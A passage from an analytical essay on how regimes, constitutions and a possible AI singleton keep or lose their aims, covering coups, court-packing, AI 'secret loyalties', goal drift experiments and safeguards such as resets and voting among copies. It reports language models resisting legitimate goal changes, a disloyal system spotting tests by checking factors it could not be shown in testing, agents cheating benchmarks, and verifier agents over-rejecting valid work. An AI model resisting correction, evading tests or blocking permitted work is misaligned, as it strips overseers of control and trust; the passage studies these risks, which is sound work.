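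Once the ruler is safely on the throne, keeping his promises is worth 100 to him in present value. If he stops paying and his captains can only refuse to fight next time, he can spend the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would cheat, so nobody would have fought for him. If the captains can depose him as soon as he cheats any of them, cheating is worth nothing, and they can believe his promises.

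Myerson therefore concludes that a strong leader needs a court, a place where his main supporters meet, hear one another's complaints and can turn on him together. In the example, a ruler whose supporters cannot communicate cannot raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. With a weak court, whose members can desert him but not depose him, the limit is about 16. Neither ruler could compete with one who has 30 captains and a court strong enough to depose him.

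Myerson calls the standards to which supporters hold a leader the leader's "personal constitution". These standards need not be written down or fair to anyone outside the court. But they can help make a written constitution binding if supporters would see the leader violating it much as they would see him cheating one of them. Even Louis XIV, often considered the model of an absolute monarch, had to respect aristocratic rights and the privileges of his court.

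If this is right, personal rule that lasts already contains rules, enforced by people with the power to remove the ruler. That fits the record of dictatorships, in which regimes with a royal family or a dominant party outlived those that depended on one man. However, Anne Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's control over resources. A council that meets every month but controls nothing would not protect anyone.

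Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are obvious difficulties for the argument, because both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that a tyrant can stop people from combining against him by making them suspect one another, but that nobody would have helped him to power had they expected this, so his early supporters must have made a mistake. He adds that the Soviet elite secured its privileges after Stalin's death. This is a reasonable defence of a model meant to describe the usual pattern, but it is less reassuring about a singleton, where one such mistake might be enough.

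The argument also depends on there being external challengers. Myerson says that absolutism is weak in competition because every regime eventually faces an external challenge and then needs willing supporters. A singleton has no external rivals, so although its ruler would need a court to win the world, he could be much better off without one afterwards. Whether he could get rid of it would depend on who still had the weapons.

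The need for private investment might restrain the ruler a little. In later work, Myerson argues that an authoritarian ruler may gain from letting people speak and organise, because investors fear putting money into a country where he can take it at no political risk. More private investment gives him a larger tax base. A world ruler with plenty of machine labour and no competitors to keep up with would need private investors less, and so would have less reason to reassure them.

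### Taking over a ruler

The court that makes a ruler's promises believable can also sell his throne. Guards strong enough to protect him from everyone else are also a threat to him. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own bodyguard, killed Pertinax and offered the empire to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won the auction and ruled for about two months, until a general with a larger army marched on Rome.

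A quieter way to capture a ruler is to leave him in place and make his decisions for him. The Merovingian kings of the Franks reigned for decades after their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, had taken over the government. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, took the crown as well. Japan's emperors kept their throne while shoguns held the real power for most of seven centuries. The monarchy's lifespan includes those centuries, so it overstates how long the emperors governed.

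A ruler can protect himself by appointing ministers too weak to take over. Myerson, citing Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, notes that a king who is not widely trusted may need weak ministers and generals, because an able subordinate with a larger following could replace him. But a ruler with weak ministers will hear less of what is going on. A ruler of the whole world would depend on other people's summaries for nearly everything he knew, and those who wrote them could steer his decisions without disobeying an order.

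Succession gives insiders another opportunity, because even if they cannot defeat the ruler, they can try to choose the next one. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that a dictator's death was especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. The finding that most regimes survive a dictator's death in office therefore probably applies less to a world ruler, who would presumably have concentrated more power than almost any dictator in the data. They also found that concentrated power made military regimes last longer but shortened the lives of regimes led by a party.

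Ending ageing would avoid such a crisis, but it would also give the ruler's advisers centuries to learn how to manage him.

An AI ruler could be captured through the people who train it or run its computers, even though it has no guards to bribe in the ordinary sense. Whoever controls its training can change its goals. This could be much harder to detect than a coup, since the AI would keep its name and manner and go on issuing orders through the same channels.

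Someone could also capture an AI before it took power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of "secret loyalties", where an AI appears to serve its users or the public while secretly working for someone else. The report adds that if AI systems help to build their successors, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on. The head of a company might then need to corrupt only one generation of AI, and later generations could carry the loyalty into armies and governments that didn't know about it.

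Someone could also capture an AI ruler through its hardware, since a copy could be stolen or altered at any site that holds a backup. The copies could check one another and reject any that had changed. That would stop someone who altered the copy at one site, but not someone who could send the same update to all of them.

### Taking over the rules

One way to capture a rule-based order is to pack its highest court. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's majority in the Venezuelan legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. The constitution stayed the same, but the new judges had the authority to interpret it. Ordinary law also set the number of seats on the US Supreme Court, so Franklin Roosevelt's party, with its large Senate majority, could have enlarged the court in 1937. Roosevelt's attempt failed because many of the party's senators would not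 vote for it.

Emergency powers can do more damage in less time. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended most civil liberties under the emergency article of the Weimar constitution. The decree stayed in force until 1945. In March 1933, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis had already arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and armed stormtroopers filled the building where the vote was held. Hitler never formally repealed the constitution, and had little need to because these measures let him govern without following it.

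Elites who rely on the state to keep one another in line also have to stop its armed enforcers from turning on them. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) treats this problem as central to relations between elites and governments. Elites need an enforcer strong enough to punish any one of them but too weak to defy them all together. This balance is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain for centuries as weapons change.

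Each of these routes usually requires many people to cooperate or do nothing to stop it. Chávez needed a legislative majority, and enforcing the German decree required police willing to make the arrests. Capturing a ruler, by contrast, may require only the right few people near him. But a system of rules has many offices to guard, and an attacker who fails at one can try another. Where members amend a software protocol by voting, for instance, he may buy votes.

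### Enforcers that cannot desert

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed on its third day. If machines had filled Alpha's role, the plotters would have needed only the right passwords to have the assault carried out.

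*AGI and Lock-in* argued that loyal machines could replace supporters who might defect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this point to seizures of power, which have always been limited by the need for human cooperation. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI might have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had nothing comparable. Machines wouldn't need to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in their barracks.

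The same change protects a ruler from his generals but weakens a constitution by removing the people who might have refused to help a president overturn it.

In the example with groups A and B, suppose that the ruler's machines can defeat both groups together. If both resist, A now ends up with 4 and B with 7, the same as if each had resisted alone. B therefore gains nothing by joining in, so the threshold of 1/4 disappears and no discount factor makes resistance worthwhile. Myerson's court breaks down in a similar way. Captains could hold the ruler to his promises because he needed them to win battles, but he doesn't need them if machines will fight without reward.

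For a while, though, he would still need the people who design the machines, make their chips and allow them into the armed forces. They would be the last supporters he depends on, and their position would be worse than that of Myerson's captains, because once the machines work they could not punish a ruler who cheats them. If they understand this, they should refuse to help unless limits on the ruler are built into the machines first. But people in this position don't always understand it, as Stalin's supporters showed.

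### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits of this kind. AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings would serve their principals, the people they work for, only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their principal. A henchman may still obey many laws out of caution, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

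Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders out of respect for the law or fear of prison. An AI henchman has neither motive and would refuse only to keep its principal out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes an inmate for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects the inmate's eyesight. In the United States, the inmate could sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right. If the warden were an AI, there might be nobody to sue, because the AI is not legally a person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

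They also consider forbidding governments to use AI agents, but are sceptical because the agents could make public services much better, governments may need trusted AI to oversee AI they don't trust, and a country that refused might fall behind its rivals. A singleton would have no rivals, so a world constitution could keep human police and soldiers while giving up less than any country would today. It would still lose the other benefits.

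Law-following agents could provide a lot of protection against a seizure like Vargas's. A president who announced that the constitution was void would be giving his machines an illegal order. If every agent reliably refused such orders, none would have to guess what the others would do, as soldiers must, and the constitution would be better guarded than most have ever been.

Law-abiding AI agents would offer less protection against someone who changed the law first. If they followed the law as the highest court declared it, they would have followed Venezuela's enlarged court. After March 1933 they might have obeyed Hitler's cabinet, unless they could judge for themselves that a vote held among stormtroopers was invalid. Giving them that much discretion means relying on AI systems to judge which governments are legitimate, which moves the order some way towards rule by an agent.

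*Law-Following AI* also does not require perfect obedience to every law, and would let an agent sometimes take an action that it thinks may be illegal. That seems sensible, since officials who never took a legal risk would get very little done. But a clever usurper would try to keep each step legally doubtful rather than clearly illegal. Someone must also confirm that the agents are what their makers say they are. *Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes role might first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. An agent with a secret loyalty would be built to pass that demonstration, and whoever can retrain the agents after they pass could get around the whole scheme.

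### One large target or many small ones

Someone can take over an agent-based order by capturing only the ruler. A rule-based order usually spreads authority among judges, legislators and commanders, so an attacker has to capture several of them. How much safer this makes the order depends on what happens to an office after someone captures it.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing a lone ruler. Suppose another order has nine guardians, each with the same independent 1% yearly risk, and falls when an attacker controls five of them at once.

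| Who guards the order | Half-life | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 69 years | 13% |
| Nine guardians, and captured ones stay captured | 69 years | 0.3% |
| Nine guardians, with honest replacements for captured ones after 10 years on average | about 3,000 years | 96% |
| As above, plus a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 that all nine fall together | about 570 years | 79% |

If captured guardians stay captured, nine guardians are no safer than a lone ruler in the long run. After 20 years, the nine have about a 1% chance of having lost their majority, while the lone ruler has an 18% chance of having been captured. After 69 years both chances are 50%, because each guardian is as likely as not to have been captured. By year 200 the nine are much worse off, since nearly all of them have been captured.

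If the order can find and replace a captured guardian within about ten years, an attacker must capture five before the order replaces them, and the half-life rises more than fortyfold. Fixed terms, elections and audits are all ways to find or replace captured guardians. A lone ruler could in principle be replaced too, but only if some other body, in effect a strong court, could recognise that he had been captured and remove him.

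The numbers are invented, and a ruler with the whole world's resources might face far less than a 1% risk, since he could use them all to protect one mind. A constitutional order would have to protect hundreds of offices. Still, in this calculation a rule-based order with human enforcers has a clear advantage over a lone ruler if it keeps replacing those enforcers, and little or no advantage if it doesn't.

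Machine enforcement affects the last row most. Anyone who controls an AI's training can corrupt every copy of it with a single change. Nobody can do that to human judges and generals, although they can share a prejudice or panic at the same time. An order could reduce this danger by using AI systems from makers who don't share code, staff or training data, and by letting each system inspect the others. Nine copies of one model would protect it from this danger no better than one copy, whether its constitution provides for nine judges or for a king.

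## How the aims of a ruler or an AI change

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. He conquered the kingdom of Kalinga in a war that, by his own count, killed 100,000 people. He then announced his remorse in rock inscriptions and urged his descendants not to seek new conquests. His government had given up one of its main aims, but a list of rulers or regimes would show no break, because he kept his throne and nobody had captured him.

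Most people would call Ashoka's change of heart an improvement, but it was still value drift if his younger self would have rejected it, as his conduct in the war suggests. An official in a rule-based order who changes in this way is still bound by a written text, whereas nobody has the authority to hold the head of an agent-based order to his old aims.

### Age, persuasion and time

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several things that change people's goals, including hunger, ageing, social pressure, new information and new arguments. A world ruler need not go hungry, and medicine may end ageing, but others could still persuade him to change his goals.

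Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that repression tends to increase during long personalist reigns. This may be a sign that the rulers' aims change, but it is weak evidence, because a ruler with unchanged aims who felt less safe would also repress more.

It is hard to say whether slow change in a ruler's aims counts as drift, because the answer depends on which of his earlier views is used as the standard. If his aims shift a little every decade and he approves of each shift, then in year 1,000 he may hold aims that seemed reasonable to him in year 990 but that he would have gone to war to prevent in year 1.

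A ruler might try to stop the process by altering his own mind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, most easily if their minds run on computers. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith whatever the evidence. Some preferences would also be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on having that wish. A ruler who fixed his beliefs and preferences this way could not be persuaded to change them, but he could never correct a mistake in them either.

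MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the state with copies of himself, but these copies could come into conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. Even if the copies agreed on everything else, they might disagree about which of them should be in charge.

### When one person replaces another

Unless rulers stop dying, their aims also have to survive a change of ruler. It is hard to measure how much the individual matters, because leaders often fall when a country is already in trouble. Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident. They found 57 such deaths among the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to events. The timing of the other deaths was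 close to random, so a lasting change in economic growth afterwards suggests that the leader had made a difference.

Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. When highly autocratic leaders died, annual growth rose by as much as three percentage points. Mozambique is one of the clearest cases. Its economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party communist state. After Machel died in 1986, his foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, took over, moved towards free markets and established a multi-party system. Growth then averaged 2.4% a year, with the same party still in power.

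Growth is an indirect measure of aims, since a more competent successor with the same aims could also raise it. Two of Jones and Olken's other findings are more relevant to aims: autocrats affected growth directly through fiscal and monetary policy, and their deaths tended to lead to more democracy. Aims can also change without an obvious effect on growth. Taiwan's growth showed no obvious break when Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975 and his son took over, but in 1987 the son ended nearly four decades of martial law. So most regimes survive a dictator's death in office, but they may then act quite differently.

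Caplan's view that succession changed communist ideology fits this pattern. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Both countries kept the same ruling party. In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan explains that revolutions select for ruthless, risk-taking true believers, and that little improves until the founding generation has died.

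A founder could try to train heirs who share his beliefs. Caplan argues that if a totalitarian state's future leaders learn about the outside world, they may lose faith in the system, but if they stay ignorant of it, the country will fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its heirs ignorant. Caplan therefore names two great dangers: movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

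The argument is more persuasive about rivals than about generations. Deng belonged to the founding generation, and Nikita Khrushchev had served Stalin for decades before denouncing him in 1956. A ruler who punishes dissent has trouble finding out what his heirs really want, and closing the borders would not help with that. North Korea has done better at preserving its founder's system by passing power from father to son twice, but two successions are very few. If each heir had a 90% chance of keeping the founder's aims and each reign lasted 25 years, the chance that those aims survived would fall below 50% after about 160 years.

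### Why an AI might guard its goals

An AI ruler would not need an heir. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that it would also resist any change in what it wants, a tendency Bostrom later called "goal-content integrity". An agent uses its current goal to judge its options, including whether to let that goal change. It can predict that its future self would work for the new goal and that less of what it now wants would get done, so it has a reason to refuse. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and considers an alteration that would make it enjoy burning them. Its love of books is enough to make it refuse, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

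Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might have preferences about its own goals, or it might gain by changing them if others could see the change and would treat it differently as a result. For example, an agent that truly wanted revenge could make more believable threats. A singleton has no equals to bargain with, so the second exception should matter less to it.

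Some current AI systems behave roughly as the argument predicts. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

But the argument concerns only an agent's motive to resist a change in its aims, not its ability to do so. An agent can't resist a change unless it notices the change coming. People who dread becoming bitter sometimes do anyway, through a long series of experiences, none of which seemed dangerous.

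### Goals that change through learning

An AI that stored its goal separately from its knowledge could learn any amount without changing the goal. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human values seem to be spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, and the same may be true of AI. If so, learning could change an AI's values as a side effect. An AI that ruled the world could hardly avoid learning, since it would have to deal with situations its makers never saw.

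A separate file might not be enough either, because a goal refers to things in the world, and an agent's ideas about what the world contains can change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. He imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model. The goal in the file is unchanged, but the agent no longer knows what would satisfy it.

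De Blanc's partial solution was to translate the new model into the old one. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives a score to each state in the old model. Let φ be a map that takes each state in the new model to the state, or mixture of states, that it most resembles in the old one. The agent can then score a new state s by

U(φ(s))

To find φ, his program looked for the translation that gave the two models the most similar predictions of what the agent would see and what its actions would do.

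He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. The program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, so the agent still went to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. It matched the new middle position about half with each of the old inner positions. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the translation would have assigned full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one, which did not exist in the model that defined the agent's goal.

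De Blanc presented his method as a first step. It works only for simple models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. But its makers care about the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal instead. For a singleton, the troublesome concepts would probably be "person", "death" and "consent" rather than temperature. A ruler who set out to protect every person would have to decide what that meant once people could copy themselves.

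### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal during long tasks. Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in. The two goals required different stocks. Each agent then received emails and news reports in favour of the other goal, but no order to switch. The main drift score was the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

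When the instructions only stated the goal, agents pursuing profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents minimising emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents explicitly that this was their sole goal greatly reduced drift.

Agents had more trouble dropping a temporary goal in another version, where they had to make money first in order to reduce emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of money-making, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its main goal even after 64. The agents that drifted seemed to be continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. The result suggests a risk for any ruler who plans to secure power first and use it for something else later.

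Newer models drifted less in a similar simulation by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026). *Inherited Goal Drift* reports almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a simulated emergency room, however, nearly all the models recovered after taking over.

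Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a legitimate change of goal. After 15 steps, they rewrote the original instructions to change the goal from profit to lower emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. An AI ruler that behaved like this would be stable, but would also ignore a correction from the people entitled to make one.

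An AI's aims can drift more readily in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents on 12 tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another and comments in the code that argued for the other value. When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security, the same model did not drift. Agents mostly moved towards values they already held strongly, though Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure.

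Agents can also lose their rules during long tasks. When an agent's record of its work outgrows its working memory, the software replaces the record with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models that never broke a rule while it was in their working memory. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of trials. Restoring the original rule after each summary reduced this to zero.

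*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether three rules against cheating survived repeated summaries of an AI's memory. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. In real programming sessions, summaries lost about 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. The losses did not explain the cheating in these experiments, because the cheating began before the first summary. Still, an AI ruler with this kind of memory might forget the limits on its power long before it forgot its projects. Given Chen's remedy, this would probably be one of the easier kinds of drift to prevent.

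All these experiments tested goals that people gave in written instructions, over tasks that took hours at most. None measured whether years of learning would change the values a system acquired in training, a question that matters more for a singleton. Developers have also replaced many of these models, and the improvement between 2025 and 2026 suggests that some of the drift was a weakness of early systems.

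### Storage, resets and supervision

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that individual AI systems might drift and ask how an institution could still keep its aims. If it stores several copies of its data and repairs any copy that differs from the majority, the chance that random damage alters the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. It can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part on several machines and using the most common answer. The extra computation is manageable, since a calculation of w steps then needs a number of steps proportional to w log(w).

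This makes it very unlikely that a hardware fault would change a goal. But it doesn't protect against values changing through learning, which happens even when the machines work perfectly.

The next safeguard is to reset systems to a state the institution has already tested. The institution could reset routine systems often. For a new or important question, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no chance to drift. MacAskill would use such a copy to check the AIs that enforce a constitution.

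A fresh copy would have no information about events after its makers stored it, so someone would have to brief it. This is risky because Menon and colleagues found that models that were sound on their own picked up bad habits from another agent's record. It would probably be safer to give the copy the facts it needs and leave out its predecessors' decisions. A human ruler with an uploaded mind could use resets too, but he would lose everything he had experienced since the last one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and possibly for AI systems.

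Some work requires too much accumulated knowledge for the AI doing it to be reset often. A research AI, for example, might have to think about one subject for years. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it and approve each new design or insight. They would not have to understand all of its work, as long as they could stop anything catastrophic. They could also test it in simulated crises and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

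Testers cannot simulate some situations. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until someone showed it the factors of an enormous number. Testers could not work out the factors, but the system could quickly check them and know that it was not being tested. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest watching a system especially closely whenever it meets something that testers could not have produced.

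Supervisors' aims can also drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifying agents that wrongly reject work that already meets the overall goal, because they put too much weight on their own task of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. Supervisors like these would be unlikely to overthrow a government, but they could block so many of its decisions that it could no longer act.

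### Voting among copies

The last safeguard is a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds, which should remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose five copies vote on a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong if at least three are, and the chance of that is

10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

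or about once in 100,000 decisions. Now suppose the copies also share a flaw that makes them all wrong together once in 1,000 decisions.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority with the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A government that made one such decision a day would get one wrong about every 280 years if its five copies were independent, but every 2.7 years if they shared the flaw. Adding copies would hardly help in the second case, because the shared flaw alone causes an error once in 1,000 decisions.

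Copies of one AI share their training, so they are likely to share flaws. Finnveden and his co-authors would give the copies different summaries of a case, with the arguments in different orders. That should catch mistakes that depend on how the case is presented, but not mistakes that come from the training. Using AIs from different makers should catch more of those and would also make capture harder, but it would be harder to be sure that the AIs all started with the same aims.

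Voting can make wrong decisions more likely if the copies drift far enough. If each copy had a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time. The institution would have to reset the copies well before they drifted that far, just as an order with nine guardians has to replace the captured ones before they become a majority.

### Telling drift from learning

All of these safeguards, except storage, require someone to recognise drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of it. An AI may contradict a value that its original version stated clearly. A less-informed copy, after hearing a faithful summary of the AI's reasoning, may be confident that the AI has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the AI's judgement may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

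The less-informed copy may not be able to tell whether the newer version has reasoned badly or learned something, though. Suppose a ruler founds an order to protect all conscious beings and believes that only humans and animals are conscious. Centuries later, the AI in charge concludes that some machines are conscious too and begins to spend a great deal on their welfare. A stored copy of the original AI hears a summary and objects, but it may not know enough to follow the newer version's reasoning. Giving the copy a veto would prevent the order from ever acting on a discovery that would have shocked its founder, but without a veto the copy can't stop an AI that really has drifted. A longer briefing would make the copy a better judge, but would also expose it to whatever changed the newer version.

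Nobody has solved this problem even for much simpler systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift. How to tell whether an agent has changed its priorities because of new intelligence or because it misunderstood its orders remains an open problem.

### The price of halting inquiry

An institution that feared drift enough could avoid it by not learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how it might train weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep those arguments from everyone else. It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or stop technological and social change so that it never had to apply its old values to a new case. Even incoherent values could last under such a regime, because nobody would examine them closely enough to discover the incoherence.

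However, the institution would also keep its mistakes. In the example above, if the machines really were conscious, it would go on neglecting beings that its founder meant to protect. It might also stop technological progress before it could leave Earth, which should become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. With no rivals to overtake it, a singleton could stagnate until it met a danger it had never learned to handle.

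Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storage, and they cannot rule out every possible source. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so while stagnating completely. But a ruler who refused to learn would give up much of the advantage Plato saw in a wise ruler, who could respond to what the law had not foreseen.

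## How a fixed text changes meaning

A written constitution can change in meaning without a change of heart like Ashoka's. Somebody has to decide what its words require in each case, and those decisions can add up to a very different constitution.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". A general word has clear cases that nearly everyone recognises, and other cases where there are reasons for and against applying it.

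Hart thought better drafting could reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. Drafters can't foresee every situation, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't imagine. Those who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists but had not weighed it against the pleasure of children in toy cars. A judge has to make that choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

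Drafters can add instructions for interpreting the text, which lawyers call canons, but these also consist of general words that need interpreting. Drafters can instead write a rigid definition that applies whatever the consequences. Hart objected that this settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will involve.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the clear cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether a rule against vehicles in the park applied to it without knowing what the rule was for.

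Hart's view seems closer to how law works day to day. Most disputes never reach a court because the answer is obvious, and he thought sceptics paid too much attention to difficult appeals. Some rules also leave much less to interpretation than others. A ban on killing needs only a few exceptions, whereas a requirement to charge a "fair rate" leaves nearly everything to the official who applies it. Over centuries, though, new inventions and customs will keep adding cases the drafters never considered, and every rule-based order will need someone to decide them.

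### Whether the interpreter is the real lawgiver

In *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon preached before George I in 1717, Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, argued that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret" laws is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them. He directed this argument at the clergy, who he thought would be ruling a kingdom of their own if Christians had to accept their interpretation of Christ's laws.

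Hoadly also said that a word can be used by so many people that it ends up meaning the opposite of what its first users meant. "Religion", he said, had once meant virtue and charity, but in most countries it had come to mean almost everything else, especially the exact observance of times, places and forms.

If Hoadly was right, a rule-based order may be an agent-based order whose ruler is its highest court. The text is supposed to prevail when it conflicts with the people in charge, but a court with final authority to interpret the text can deny that there is a conflict.

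Hart answered with an example from sport. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final, the score becomes whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule stays the same, so a final decision can still be wrong, and anyone can see the mistake if the scorer awards a run when the batsman never moved. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the scorer decides. Players can tolerate some bad decisions, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough, they must either stop accepting the decisions or admit that they are now playing scorer's discretion.

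This is a good reply to the claim that all rule-based orders are really agent-based, but it gives less assurance that a rule-based order will stay rule-based. Hart accepted that judges might jointly ignore even the clearest statutes, and that if everyone went along with them, the system would have become something else. If the change were slow, nobody could say which decision had completed it.

Precedent is one restraint on judges, because a court that follows earlier decisions has less room for its own preferences. Hart noted that such a court can still narrow an old rule by finding a difference between the earlier case and the current one, or widen the rule by dropping a restriction.

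Precedent can also let meaning wander a long way if each generation of judges looks only at what the previous one decided. Suppose that each decade's judges misread their predecessors by a random amount, typically one unit. The errors partly cancel, so the typical distance from the original meaning after n decades is √n units, which is about 3 after a century and 32 after 10,000 years. Now suppose that judges also return to the original text each decade and correct a tenth of the accumulated distance. If x is the distance in one decade and e is the new error, the distance in the next decade is

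0.9x + e

and its typical size never exceeds 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 units. The correction makes little difference over a century but an enormous one over 10,000 years. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that later judges can still understand the text as its authors did. If the words have shifted as Hoadly described, they would need old dictionaries, records of debates and worked examples to make the correction. Errors that all lean the same way would also accumulate much faster than random ones.

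Many judges must also publish their reasons, which makes some rulings hard to defend. If a judge interpreted a four-year term as an eight-year one, other lawyers would notice, however clever the argument, but that would matter only if someone could act on it.

The most effective restraint on interpreters is therefore other officials who can overrule them or refuse to follow them. Hoadly said that interpreters in ordinary states are not absolute, because the legislators are still present and can take back the power to interpret. His argument that interpreters become lawgivers applied to Christ's laws because Christ no longer intervened to correct mistakes. The founders of a constitution also stop intervening when they die, so its interpreters become lawgivers in the same sense unless some living body can correct them.

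### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

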